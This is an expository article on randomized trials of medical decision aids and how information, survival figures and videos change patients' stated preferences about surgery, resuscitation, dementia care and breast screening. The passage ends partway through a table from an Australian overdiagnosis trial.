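# How Information Changes Stated Preferences: Evidence from Medical Decision Aids

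## What decision aids are and how trials measure a change of preference

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or computer program for someone facing a choice about their health. It sets out the benefits and harms of each option and usually helps the person work out how much each of these matters to them. Aids exist for breast surgery, joint replacement, cancer screening, depression, prenatal testing and care near the end of life. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials, covers 209 randomized trials of aids for 71 decisions, with 107,698 participants in total.

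Trials of decision aids provide evidence on how much facts change what people say they want, though doctors mostly want to know whether the aids lead to better decisions. The effect of facts is hard to study in ordinary life because people who look for them differ from people who don't. In a trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the facts, then ask both groups what they would choose. The results matter to anyone who acts on another person's wishes, including surgeons and AI assistants, because those wishes may be based on a mistake.

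### What an aid contains

Under the Cochrane review's definition, a decision aid must at least make the decision explicit, give evidence-based information about the options, and help people clarify their values. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, add a description of the health problem and list as optional the probabilities of the outcomes, stories from other patients, and guidance through the steps of deciding. It is a little surprising that probabilities are optional, because a patient can learn from an aid without them that an operation sometimes fails but not how often, and a patient with a mistaken belief may need that number.

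A decision aid does not recommend anything. This is part of the definition in *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013), which adds that an aid should prepare people for a consultation without replacing it.

The part of a decision aid that helps with values is called values clarification. Lewis, Golin and colleagues (2010) describe a simple version in *A targeted decision aid for the elderly*. Their aid was for people aged 75 and over who were deciding whether to be screened for bowel cancer. The printed pages explained that this cancer usually grows slowly, so a person must expect to live another five to ten years to benefit from finding it early, and that screening extends about one life for every 1,000 people screened. A research assistant then showed the person nine pairs of cards, each with a blue card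 in favor of screening and a yellow card against it. One pair concerned whether the person would want to know about a cancer that would never trouble them. Another concerned how much they would mind preparing for and having a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Each blue card chosen counted +1 and each yellow card −1, so totals ranged from −9 to +9. The assistant read back the total, said which way the person seemed to lean, and asked whether they agreed.

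By 2003 hundreds of aids existed or were in preparation, and patients had no easy way to tell a good one from a bad one. A more serious worry was that aids could bias patients' choices, since evidence was emerging that they could lower the number of hysterectomies and back operations. Researchers and clinicians therefore founded the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration, or IPDAS, at a conference in Swansea that September. More than 100 people from 14 countries rated proposed criteria on a nine-point scale, and the group kept the 74 with a median rating of 7 or more. Volk and colleagues report that criteria on patients' stories fell short, largely because of doubts about whether stories help people or bias them.

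Seventy-four criteria are a lot to apply, and the group later agreed on a minimum set. A tool must meet six criteria to count as a decision aid and six more for certification, with another four for aids about screening. Version 4 of the standards, which *Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring* reproduces, has seven qualifying criteria. The aid must describe the condition, describe the decision, identify its audience, list the options, give their good features, give their bad features, and help patients clarify their values. Washington State has certified aids against the IPDAS criteria since 2016, and clinicians who use a certified aid there gain extra legal protection.

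The decision aid tested in a given trial may not meet the published standards. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, a systematic review, found values clarification in only 68% of the aids it covered. Fewer than a quarter disclosed whether their authors stood to gain or lose by what patients chose. When researchers report that "information" changed people's preferences, it is therefore useful to check what the information was.

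### Which decisions suit an aid

A decision aid is useful when the best option depends on what the patient values. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care*, a brief from researchers who map how medical practice varies across the United States, uses early breast cancer as its main example. Survival is about the same whether a surgeon removes the whole breast (mastectomy) or only the tumor (lumpectomy), but the other consequences differ. A woman who chooses mastectomy loses the breast and may want a prosthesis or reconstruction, while a woman who chooses lumpectomy may need radiation and lives with the risk that the cancer will return in the same place and require another operation. An aid would serve no purpose for a hip fracture, because the injury hurts badly, doctors can diagnose it with confidence, and surgeons and patients agree on repairing it.

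Patients' values often don't determine which treatment they get, even when the right choice depends on those values. Among women with early breast cancer on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, 48% had a lumpectomy around Elyria, Ohio, in 1992–93, compared with 23% in Cleveland and under 12% in Columbus. Women in neighboring cities are unlikely to differ that much in what they want, so the opinions of local surgeons are the better explanation. In a Canadian study, physicians identified people who would benefit from knee surgery, but only 14% of those people preferred surgery when researchers asked what they wanted.

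If no option is right for everyone, researchers cannot check a new preference against a correct answer. They also cannot judge it by how the patient fares. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, compare such a choice to a bet, which one should judge by the odds and not by the result. If a patient weighs the risks, chooses surgery and then suffers a rare complication, the complication does not make the choice a bad one.

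### Beliefs, values, preferences and uptake

Suppose a woman who wanted an operation reads an aid and no longer wants it. Her *stated preference*, the option she names when someone asks, has changed. Her *beliefs* about the options, such as the chance of success, may also have changed, as may her *values*, meaning how good or bad she considers each outcome. She may or may not go on to have the operation. *Uptake* is the share of people who actually had the test or treatment. Researchers often also record an *intention*, a stated plan to take an option, such as having a screening test.

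A little arithmetic shows how a fact can reverse a preference while values stay put. The woman rates a successful operation at 100, her present state at 60 and a failed operation at 40. If she declines surgery she stays at 60. Surgery is a gamble, and its score is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. Writing *p* for the chance of success:

score of surgery = 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 60*p*

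She arrives believing that *p* is 90%, which gives surgery a score of 94. She wants surgery because staying as she is scores only 60. She then learns from the aid that the true figure is 30%, which lowers surgery's score to 58, so she now prefers to stay as she is. Her three ratings have not changed. The break-even chance, where 40 + 60*p* equals 60, is one third.

The same calculation shows that a large correction can leave a preference unchanged. If the true figure had been 40%, surgery would have scored 64 and she would still have wanted it, even though her estimate had dropped by 50 percentage points. So an unchanged preference doesn't prove that a person ignored the facts. A fact reverses a preference only when the person's break-even chance lies between their old and new estimates.

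A change of values can produce the same reversal. Suppose her belief stays at 90%, but her rating of her present state rises from 60 to 95, perhaps because she has watched a video of people living well with her condition. Surgery scores 94, so she turns it down. Researchers who recorded only her stated preference would see the same switch in both cases. To tell the cases apart, they need to measure her beliefs separately, and ideally her values too.

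The sum is an idealization. It follows expected utility theory, which describes how a consistent person would weigh risks, but Sepucha and colleagues point out that real people depart from the theory. They tend to avoid risks when they read statistics as gains and accept risks when they read them as losses, so the wording alone can reverse a preference. Values can also change, although the sum treats the three ratings as fixed. Volk and colleagues write that aids help patients to "construct" their values as well as clarify them, and a patient who constructs a value halfway through an exercise did not hold it at the start.

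A 2026 trial with patients who had severe hip or knee arthritis, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, shows how far these quantities can come apart. At the first measurement, 65% of the patients in the aid group preferred joint replacement, against 76% in the control group. The gap in scheduled operations was wider, 65% against 87%. By six months it had narrowed to 79% against 88%, which could be chance. Yet the two groups did about equally well on the knowledge test, with 58% of patients counting as well informed. If the aid moved these preferences, the test did not pick up how. (The researchers randomized clusters of patients and not individuals, so differences between the clusters may account for some of the gap.)

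### Net and gross shifts

Most trials randomly assign people to a decision aid or to usual care, then compare the two groups, or arms. Usual care typically includes some information. In the Cochrane review, it could be general information, a risk assessment, a lay summary of a clinical guideline, material on an unrelated topic, or nothing. The difference between arms therefore measures what the aid adds to whatever the control arm received, and a small difference may mean only that the control arm's information was already good.

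Randomization makes the arms alike at the start, apart from luck, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the aid. That difference measures only the net shift in preferences. For example, if 60 of 100 people want surgery in the control arm and 55 of 100 want it in the aid arm, the aid may have turned five people against surgery and changed nobody else's preference, or it may have turned 25 against it and 20 towards it. If the aid arm would otherwise have matched the control arm exactly, the gross shift (the number of people who changed their preference in either direction) could be anywhere from 5 to 85.

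The same facts can move patients' preferences in opposite directions. Suppose an operation has a 50% chance of success. A patient who thought the chance was 90%, and who would want the operation only if it were above 70%, no longer wants it after learning the true figure. Another patient, who thought the chance was 20% and would want the operation if it were above one third, now does. Both patients' beliefs have become more accurate, but the number who want the operation is unchanged.

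To see movement of this kind, researchers have to question the same people twice. Lewis and colleagues did so with 46 people. Before the aid 31 of them wanted bowel screening and afterwards 28 did, a difference well within chance. Seven people had in fact switched, five against screening and two in favor. *A Decision Aid to Support Shared Decision Making About Mechanical Ventilation*, a study of patients with severe lung disease, has an even flatter total. Among those who had already thought about the question, ten wanted full treatment, including a breathing tube, five refused the tube and six were unsure. After the aid the numbers were 11, five and five. Yet five participants said that their decision had changed. Three of them had gone from refusing the tube to full treatment. The other two had moved away from full treatment, one to a trial period on the tube and one to refusal. (The five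 may include people from outside the group of 21, so the counts need not tally.)

Sometimes nearly everyone who changes their preference moves in the same direction. Scalia, Elwyn and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Preference Shift and Effects on Patient Knowledge and Decisional Conflict*, studied 164 people who had found an online aid about the PSA test, a blood test that can point to prostate cancer. The number who wanted the test fell from 121 to 47, with 76 people switching away from it and two towards it.

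That result is striking, but a before-and-after study has no control group, so it cannot show what people would have answered the second time without the aid. People may also change their answers because they have talked to a doctor in between or guessed what the questioner hopes to hear. The users in this study stated a preference after each of ten screens of information, which is not how people usually make decisions. Of the 467 who began, 281 did not finish, and those who did may have been the ones who found the information persuasive.

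A trial can both randomize participants and question them before the intervention. Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, drew a sample of 7,400 German women aged 50 and randomized women to a decision aid or the standard mammography brochure. They collected answers online at the start, after the intervention and three months later. With a baseline from both arms, researchers can count the switches in each direction and subtract those that occur under usual care. They still can't tell whether the aid changed a particular woman's mind, because she might have changed it anyway.

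### Whether people stand by the new preference

*Endorsement* is a person's approval, on reflection, of the preference they hold after learning the facts. Someone may hold a new preference with conviction or disown it within a week. Philosophers dispute how much authority informed preferences have, but on any view endorsement seems relevant. Trials seldom measure it directly, so researchers mostly have to infer it from stability, values-choice concordance, decision regret and uptake.

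*Stability* is whether a person gives the same preference when researchers ask again later. A stable preference is some evidence of conviction, though people can also repeat an old answer out of habit.

*Values-choice concordance* is agreement between the option a person picks and the values they report. Researchers have computed it in different ways. Among the trials that Sepucha and colleagues reviewed, two counted the patients whose treatment matched their stated preference. Two others used regression to see how well patients' ratings of their goals predicted their choices. Six used a composite called *informed choice*, which in screening trials means adequate knowledge and an intention that fits the person's attitude. Some versions of the composite, however, count people as having made an informed choice if they know enough, feel clear about their values and have a definite intention,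 without checking that the intention fits the values. A rise in such a score may show only that people learned something and felt more certain.

The share of patients whose treatment matches their stated preference can be a misleading measure when some patients have no preference. In *Effectiveness of a Decision Aid Plus Standard Care in Surgical Management*, a trial with breast cancer patients, surgery matched the stated preference for 57.9% of the control group and for 71.3% and 75.3% of the two aid groups. But 22.8% of the control group had said they were unsure what they wanted, compared with 9.6% and 12.5% of the aid groups. A woman with no preference cannot receive the operation she prefers, so some of the improvement may be due to more women in the aid groups having a preference.

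*Decision regret* is a questionnaire score for how much people wish they had chosen otherwise, once they have lived with the choice. *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested the standard version on four groups of patients. Its five statements are reproduced in the *Protocol* of the PhenX Toolkit, a public library of research questionnaires. They include "It was the right decision", "I regret the choice that was made", "The choice did me a lot of harm" and one about whether the person would make the same choice again. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Scorers reverse the two negative statements, convert each answer to a scale from 0 to 100 and take the average, with 100 as the most regret. Because people answer in hindsight, they may well regret a sound decision that turned out badly, or not regret a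 careless one that turned out well. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure soon after the aid is used, while others reply that later feelings should count because people go on interpreting a decision long after they make it.

*Uptake* measures what patients do, which is harder to fake than an answer on a form. Preferences predict uptake. *Predictors of patients' choices for breast-conserving therapy or mastectomy* reports that 90% of the women who at first preferred to keep the breast chose to do so, and 85% of those who preferred mastectomy chose it. But uptake also depends on what doctors offer and recommend. The Dartmouth Atlas Project reports that when two American health plans introduced an aid for men with enlarged prostates, the rate of prostate surgery fell by 40%, while the rate at a comparison site did not change. These rates don't show whether the men who went without surgery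 were glad of it.

Trials also commonly report *decisional conflict*, a score for how uncertain, uninformed or unclear about their values people feel. The questionnaire in the scale's *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) begins with an unscored question about which option the person prefers. Sixteen scored statements follow, including "I know the risks and side effects of each option", "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me" and "I feel sure about what to choose". Scores run from 0 for no conflict to 100 for extreme conflict. People who score below 25 tend to act on their decision, while people who score above 37.5 tend to put it off or feel unsure about carrying it out.

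A few of the sixteen items come close to measuring endorsement, such as "My decision shows what is important to me" and "I expect to stick with my decision". But the second is a prediction that the decision will last, and the total score averages these items with others about knowledge and support. The subscale for feeling informed responds most consistently to different kinds of decision support, so a lower total can mean little more than that people feel better informed. Different measures can also give different results. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) found better agreement between values and choices but no drop in decisional conflict.

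Trials measure some outcomes much more often than others. *Are We Improving?* (Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 49 trials and found that 73% tested knowledge but only 24% measured values-choice concordance. Of the 273 decision-related measures in those trials, seven concerned regret. Trial reports gave evidence of validity, meaning evidence that a measure captures what it should, for only 6% of the 109 measures of how well people decided.

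The direct alternative is to ask people. In *Right choice, right time*, a study of an aid for young people with depression, researchers asked those who had reached a decision whether the treatment they had chosen was the one they most preferred and whether it matched their needs. All 53 said yes to both. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers left out everyone who was still undecided, and few people will say, minutes after choosing something, that they prefer something else. The questions also didn't cover the change in preference. Researchers could learn more by reminding people what they wanted before they saw the aid and asking which of the two preferences they now think is better.

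## End-of-life care: a survival figure and a video of dementia

If a patient's heart stops in an American hospital, staff will normally attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) unless the patient has refused it in advance. CPR involves chest compressions, artificial breathing and often electric shocks. Patients have to decide whether they want it while they are well enough to answer, and many don't know how rarely it works. In the early 1990s, researchers tried telling patients the odds. Researchers later showed people short videos, which changed preferences substantially in some trials and started a debate over whether such videos inform or persuade viewers.

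A survival figure or a two-minute video would not count as a decision aid under the IPDAS criteria, because neither helps people clarify their values. However, these interventions make it easier to trace a change in preference to its cause, because they have only one or two components, while a full aid has many.

### The odds of surviving resuscitation

*The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994) reports interviews with patients at a geriatrics practice in Denver. Of 371 eligible patients, 287 completed the interview, and their average age was 77. At first, 41% said they would want CPR if their hearts stopped during an acute illness. That share fell to 22% after they learned that the chance of surviving to leave the hospital was 10 to 17%. Among those aged 86 or over, only 6% wanted CPR after learning this.

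The patients who no longer wanted CPR had presumably overestimated their chance of survival, and their break-even chance was higher than the true 10 to 17%. The other 22% still wanted CPR at those odds. These choices could both be reasonable. The alternative to CPR is death, so a slim chance is worth taking for someone who cares only about survival, while a patient who dreads dying on a ventilator or surviving with brain damage may want good odds first.

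This explanation works only if patients were too hopeful to begin with, and there is evidence that older people are. At around the same time, other researchers taught 102 residents of a retirement community about CPR and recorded their estimates of their chances of surviving it before and after the lesson. The residents already knew the basics of the procedure, and the lesson did not add to that knowledge. But they consistently overestimated their chances of survival, and their estimates moved down toward the true figures after the lesson. Their preferences about CPR changed in three of five imagined situations. Residents with more realistic estimates also wanted CPR less often.

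The Denver interviewers also asked about a chronic illness that would leave the patient less than a year to live. Only 11% initially wanted CPR in that case, and 5% did after hearing that the chance of survival was 0 to 5%. Changing the illness from acute to chronic thus lowered the share by 30 points before patients heard any survival figure, whereas hearing the figure lowered it by 19 points in the acute case. These patients seem to have cared at least as much about the life they would have after CPR as about the odds, although they may also have guessed that a chronically ill person is less likely to survive. The researchers concluded that most older patients do not want CPR once a clinician explains the odds. That is true but a little misleading, since 59% had not opted for it in the acute case even before the explanation.

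The study had no control group, so some patients may have answered differently merely because someone asked them twice. A patient who says yes to CPR, hears a low number and then faces the same question again may also take the number as a hint. A pilot trial with 50 adolescents and young adults with advanced cancer, each paired with a caregiver, shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. According to the medical news site POCN, participants' preference for life-prolonging care declined after a planning video, but the change was not significantly different from that in the control group. (With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.)

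In Denver, asking the question a second time seems unlikely, by itself, to have cut the share almost in half, and the evidence from the retirement community suggests that the survival figure caused the drop. The interviews can't show how long the new preferences lasted, because patients gave both answers in the same interview.

### The Boston dementia trial

A survival figure can be given in one sentence, but it is harder to describe advanced dementia well enough for healthy people to decide how doctors should treat them if they develop it. Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009), in *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, tested whether a video would help. They recruited 200 people aged 65 or over at four primary care clinics around Boston. They randomly assigned 106 to hear an interviewer read a description of the disease, and 94 to hear the same description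 and then watch a two-minute video.

The description presented advanced dementia as an incurable brain illness that leaves people unable to communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. The video showed these three losses in one patient, who was 80 according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. She does not respond to attempts at conversation, then someone pushes her in a wheelchair, and finally someone feeds her pureed food. The video's narration repeated the description, so the video group heard it twice.

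All participants then chose which of three goals of care they would want if they developed the disease. Life-prolonging care meant everything a modern hospital can offer, including CPR and intensive care. Limited care allowed hospital admission, intravenous fluids and antibiotics but ruled out CPR and intensive care. Comfort care meant relieving pain and other symptoms, and going to the hospital only if comfort required it.

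| | Description only | Description and video |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Average knowledge score (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Changed preference by six weeks | 29% | 6% |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.79 |

The 22-point difference in comfort care has a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 34 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The groups differed somewhat at the start, for example in how many people had known someone with dementia. But after adjustment for health literacy and race, the odds of choosing comfort care were still 3.9 times as high in the video group. The interviewers asked about preferences only after the description or video, so the trial measured the net shift but not how many people changed their minds.

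### What the six-week answers prove

Six weeks later Volandes telephoned the participants to ask them again, and reached 89% of each group. Of the 94 he reached who had heard only the description, 27 changed their answers, compared with five of the 84 who had also seen the video.

Kappa expresses the same result with an allowance for luck. Two sets of answers will partly match even if people answer at random, and they will match more often if most people favor one option. If 86% of a group choose comfort care on each occasion, about three quarters of the answers will agree by chance alone. Writing *p*ₒ for the agreement that researchers observe and *p*ₑ for the agreement they would expect by chance:

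κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The video group's kappa of 0.79 is therefore much less impressive than its raw agreement of 94%, but it is still far above the other group's 0.35. The confidence intervals, 0.62 to 0.98 for the video group and 0.15 to 0.54 for the other group, do not overlap.

The same formula suggests which way people moved. In the description-only group, an observed agreement of 71% and a kappa of 0.35 imply a chance agreement of about 56%. If the group's choices had split at six weeks as they did at first, chance agreement would have been about 47%. The higher figure suggests that more of the group chose comfort care at six weeks, perhaps 80% or more. This calculation assumes that kappa was unweighted and that the 12 people whom Volandes could not reach resembled the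 rest. If this is right, many people who had only heard the description switched to comfort care within six weeks, and most of the gap between the groups closed.

That would count in the video's favor, because it would mean that people who had time to think, or to talk to their families, arrived at much the same choice without seeing it. But bias could also explain the result, since Volandes had filmed and edited the video himself, made the calls, and knew who had watched it. He asked the question exactly as before, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't eliminate it.

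Volandes and colleagues write that stable preferences suggest a more accurate reflection of a patient's values. Their results for the less stable group are perhaps more important. Nearly three in ten people who had listened to a careful description and chosen a goal of care chose a different one six weeks later. If a doctor had entered the first choice in these patients' medical records, the records would have shown a goal they no longer wanted.

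The video group's stable answers are harder to interpret. A disturbing scene is easy to remember, and someone who remembers it will probably give the same answer again whether or not the scene was typical of the disease. People can also hold a false belief for years if nobody corrects it. A stable answer is good evidence against a passing reaction, but it does not show that the person endorses the choice.

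### Whether the video informed people or steered them

Both groups heard the same facts, so the video can't have worked by supplying a new one, except perhaps something hard to put into words. The video group did know more afterwards. On five true-or-false questions about whether advanced dementia is curable and whether patients can communicate, recognize their families, walk and feed themselves, scores rose by 2.4 points in the video group and 1.5 in the other. Hearing the description a second time may account for some of the extra gain, and the trial was too small for the researchers to analyze in detail what influenced people's choices.

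Another trial makes it seem less likely that this kind of knowledge caused the change. It showed some of its 50 patients with malignant glioma, a brain cancer, a six-minute video of life-prolonging, basic and comfort care. *Shared decision-making interventions in neuro-oncology practice*, a systematic review, reports that 21 of the 23 patients who saw the video (91%) chose comfort care, compared with six of the 27 who heard only a description (22%). Their average knowledge scores were 5.3 and 4.6, respectively. The video group scored 0.7 of a point higher on knowledge in both trials, but the difference in comfort care was 69 percentage points in this trial and 22 in the other. The comparison is loose because the tests, patients and videos all differed. Still, if learning the tested facts were the main cause, one would expect the trial with the larger difference in preference to have the larger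 difference in knowledge too.

*Use of Video in End of Life Decision-Making* (2014), a post on a medical ethics blog, proposes an alternative explanation. The videos may provoke an emotional reaction that both leads people to choose comfort care and helps them remember the accompanying facts, much as advertisers use emotional images to make claims memorable. In that case, the higher test scores would be a side effect and would not show that knowledge had changed anybody's mind.

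The researchers had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that viewers reported feeling comfortable with the videos, as 85% did in the dementia trial. The glioma researchers conceded that an emotional response could have influenced preferences, but added that numerous specialists had checked their video for bias. The blog post rejects both answers, arguing that people are poor judges of their own emotional state and that a perfectly balanced video can still provoke strong feelings. The second point seems right, because oncologists can confirm that a scene is accurate without knowing how it will affect a frightened patient. According to *EOL video studied with cancer patients*, even Volandes found the glioma video scary to watch. He defended it by saying that patients wanted the information and that the video was meant to reinforce a conversation with a clinician.

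Volandes made a better argument to a reporter for HealthDay's *Video May Help People Make End-of-Life Choices* (2009). He said that after the video, patients and doctors mean the same thing by "advanced dementia." On this view, a person who has only heard the words is making a choice about a condition they can't picture, and the video corrects ignorance that a true-or-false test doesn't detect. Jeong and Yoon (2016), in *Lifting Shadows off the End-of-Life Care*, compare the video to the photograph a restaurant prints beside the name of an unfamiliar stew.

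If Volandes is right, people who struggle with medical language should benefit most. An earlier before-and-after study of 144 primary care patients, included in the systematic review *Death in the Digital Age*, offers some support for this. After a dementia video, patients with low health literacy became less likely to want aggressive care and more likely to want comfort care. But the video could also have frightened them. Fewer of them may also have wanted comfort care to begin with, leaving more who could switch to it. In the Boston trial, people with low health literacy were less likely to choose comfort care.

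The idea that the video supplied a missing picture fits only awkwardly with the arithmetic of ratings and probabilities. The dementia video contained no probabilities, so if it changed preferences through that arithmetic, it did so by lowering the rating people gave to life with advanced dementia. One could call that a change of values, but one could also call it a change of belief, because people must imagine a condition before they can rate it, and the video replaced a vague image with a definite one. The distinction affects how much authority the new preference has, and the trial does not settle which description is right.

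Strong feeling alone does not discredit a preference. Some reluctance to spend one's last years unable to speak or to eat without help is reasonable, and a person who felt nothing on learning these facts might not have taken them in. The more serious worry is that the video shows how a woman with dementia looks to someone nearby but not what her days are like for her, and viewers may fill that gap with their own horror. The blog post makes a related point that doctors view such images through professional experience that patients lack. A doctor talking to a patient can also notice distress and adjust, unlike a recording.

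The other difficulty is that somebody has to choose whom to film and which two minutes to keep. In *Audio‐video decision support for patients*, a review based on documentary film studies, Volandes and others accept that a filmmaker always filters reality. Kenneth Doka, a gerontologist whom HealthDay interviewed about the Boston trial, thought that an accurate and objective video could be extraordinarily effective for teaching, but said that video was "also a great tool for manipulation".

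Jeong and Yoon worry that videos sway patients in only one direction, toward declining treatment. CPR looks violent to people without medical training, so a video of it will tend to put them off, and insurers and hospitals save money when patients decline treatment. Makers of such videos have proposed involving many different groups in production as a safeguard. Jeong and Yoon consider this naive, because everyone on a committee can make the same mistake. They still support using videos and are mainly concerned about who pays for them.

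An experiment could test how much viewers' preferences depend on what a video's makers choose to show. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch one of two accurate videos of advanced dementia, one like the Boston video and one that included, for example, a patient relaxing to music. If both videos led to the same preferences, the charge of steering would be much weaker. If the preferences differed, neither set could be treated as simply what informed people want. Volandes and colleagues acknowledge that videos can favor a particular perspective, and that they tested only one video, which showed one white woman.

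### Resuscitation videos and the survival figure

Later trials combined the survival figure with video. In one, 150 patients with advanced cancer at four centers heard a description of CPR that included the likelihood of success, and 70 of them also watched a three-minute video of a patient on a ventilator and of CPR on a simulated patient. Of those who heard only the description, 48% preferred CPR, compared with 20% of those who also saw the video. Both groups heard the odds, so the images must have had an effect beyond that of the number. This effect was about as large as that of the number in Denver, although the patients and methods were too different for a close comparison.

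The video has not always made a difference. *A video depicting resuscitation did not impact upon patients' decision-making* (2018) randomly assigned hospital patients over 65 to hear a script of evidence-based information, either alone or with a video of simulated CPR. The video had no effect. The study used the decision in the hospital record by the time of discharge, rather than what patients told an interviewer just after watching. Patients have usually discussed a recorded decision with a doctor, and perhaps with family, and either conversation could erase the influence of a three-minute film. The script may also have been good enough that the video added nothing.

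Hospital patients do sometimes respond to a video. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, a meta-analysis, includes a 2016 trial of 246 people with advanced heart failure. In that trial, 68% of the video group preferred to forgo CPR, compared with 35% of a group that heard only a description. The video group also received a checklist about planning, so the video may not explain the whole difference.

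Shu, Chen and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of video decision aid on advance care planning*, pooled 14 randomized trials and found that people who had a video aid were less than half as likely to prefer life-prolonging care (risk ratio 0.43). That is a large effect, but the quality of trials in this area is a problem. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Decision aids for cancer survivors’ engagement with survivorship care services*, rated all four randomized trials of aids for planning future care at high risk of bias. Trials received such ratings partly because they lost participants before the follow-up, and partly because investigators who knew which group people were in measured subjective outcomes. The second problem also applies to the Boston trial.

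### Seven weeks later in Korea

A Korean trial isolated the effect of content better than most. It gave 204 patients with advanced cancer a video and a workbook, which covered end-of-life planning for 104 of them and pain control for the other 100. Both groups received the same amount of attention and watched a video, so any difference between them must come from the content.

The patients rated their preferences for active treatment, life-prolonging treatment and hospice care, first imagining that they would die within a year, then within several months, then within a few weeks. Immediately after the intervention, the planning group's ratings had shifted significantly relative to the other group's on eight of these nine measures. After seven weeks, the groups still differed significantly only in their preferences for hospice care when death was imagined within several months or a few weeks.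 The researchers had set a strict threshold for significance because they were making so many comparisons, so some of the other differences may have shrunk rather than disappeared.

This effect was much less durable than the one in Boston, where 94% of the video group gave the same answer after six weeks. The two trials measured different things, though, and a group's average can move back even if most of its members don't change their answers. Few of the older people in Boston had an immediate reason to revisit their answer, whereas the Korean patients already had cancer and may have had news or conversations during the seven weeks that made them more inclined toward treatment again. Preferences about a distant, imagined illness may be easier to keep.

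### Families in nursing homes

In *An advance care planning video decision support tool for nursing home residents*, Mitchell, Shaffer, Volandes and colleagues tested a 12-minute video on proxies, the people who make decisions for residents who no longer can. The trial covered 402 residents with advanced dementia in 64 nursing homes around Boston. In half of the homes, the proxies watched the video and the researchers told each resident's care team in writing which level of care the proxy preferred.

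The video did not make proxies more likely to prefer comfort care. At six months, 63% of residents in both groups of homes had an instruction not to send them to the hospital. The groups also did not differ in hospital transfers or other burdensome treatments.

The contrast with the first Boston trial fits the idea that the earlier video worked by showing people something they didn't know. A healthy 75-year-old in a clinic may never have seen anyone with advanced dementia, whereas a proxy has watched a parent or spouse lose the ability to speak and eat, and has little to learn from a video of a stranger. The contrast does not quite rule out the emotional explanation, because familiarity dulls shock as well. Proxies also decide for another person, and may feel bound by what that person once said.

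A much bigger trial also failed to change treatment. According to the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2025), the trial covered 197,692 residents of 360 nursing homes in 32 US states, and staff in 119 of the homes offered residents or their proxies a choice of five short videos on admission and every six months. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the program did not reduce hospital transfers or burdensome treatment. This result is weak evidence about preferences, because people may not have watched the videos they were offered, and even a firm preference has to reach a doctor before it can affect treatment.

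Mitchell and colleagues did find an effect at that later step. At six months, 70% of residents in the video homes had an instruction against tube feeding, compared with 62% in the other homes. Among residents whose proxies preferred comfort care, 72% in the video homes had instructions against both tube feeding and hospital transfer, compared with 53% in the other homes. So proxies in both groups wanted much the same care, but residents' records in the video homes were more likely to reflect those preferences. The written note to the care team may have contributed as much to this difference as the video did.

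## Breast screening: telling women about overdiagnosis

The trials of end-of-life videos left it unclear whether people had responded to facts or to images. An Australian trial of breast screening booklets is clearer on this point because its two booklets differed only in whether they covered overdiagnosis. The researchers also followed the women for two years, so they could check whether those who had lost interest in screening skipped it.

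Overdiagnosis, which some researchers call overdetection, is a harm of screening that most women have never heard of. ANZCTR's *Communicating the benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (2013), the trial's entry in a registry of Australian and New Zealand studies, defines it as finding through screening a breast cancer that would never have caused the woman any symptoms or health problems. Such a cancer may grow very slowly, or the woman may die of something else first. Doctors cannot tell it from a dangerous cancer, so they treat both, and some women have surgery, radiotherapy or chemotherapy without ever finding out that they didn't need it.

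In a false positive, the mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks abnormal but further tests find no cancer, whereas a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer does have cancer. Nobody can identify which patients are overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate overdiagnosis from how many more cancers are found with screening than without it, and their estimates vary widely. Pérez-Lacasta, Martínez-Alonso and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, cite estimates that screening prevents one breast cancer death for every 235 women invited over 20 years. They put overdiagnosis at 11% of breast cancers from the perspective of the whole population, or about 19% from the perspective of a woman invited to screening.

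Women who read about overdiagnosis mostly learn of an outcome they had never considered, whereas patients in the Denver study of CPR probably already had a number in mind and learned that it was too high. When ratings are combined with probabilities, screening now loses points equal to the chance of overdiagnosis multiplied by how bad the woman thinks it would be. A woman who dreads unnecessary surgery may no longer want screening, while one who cares above all about not dying of breast cancer may want it as much as before.

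### A trial that varied one body of fact

In *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2015) recruited a random sample of women aged 48 to 50 in New South Wales by telephone. The women had no personal or strong family history of breast cancer and had not had a mammogram in the past two years. The researchers randomly assigned 440 of them to a booklet that covered deaths prevented, false positives and overdiagnosis, and 439 to the same booklet without the material on overdiagnosis. About three weeks later, interviewers who did not know which booklet each woman had received asked what she knew and thought about screening and whether she intended to have it.

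| | Booklet with overdiagnosis | Booklet without |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 29% | 17% |
| Positive attitude to screening | 69% | 83% |
| Intends to have screening | 74% | 87% |
| Informed choice | 24% | 15% |
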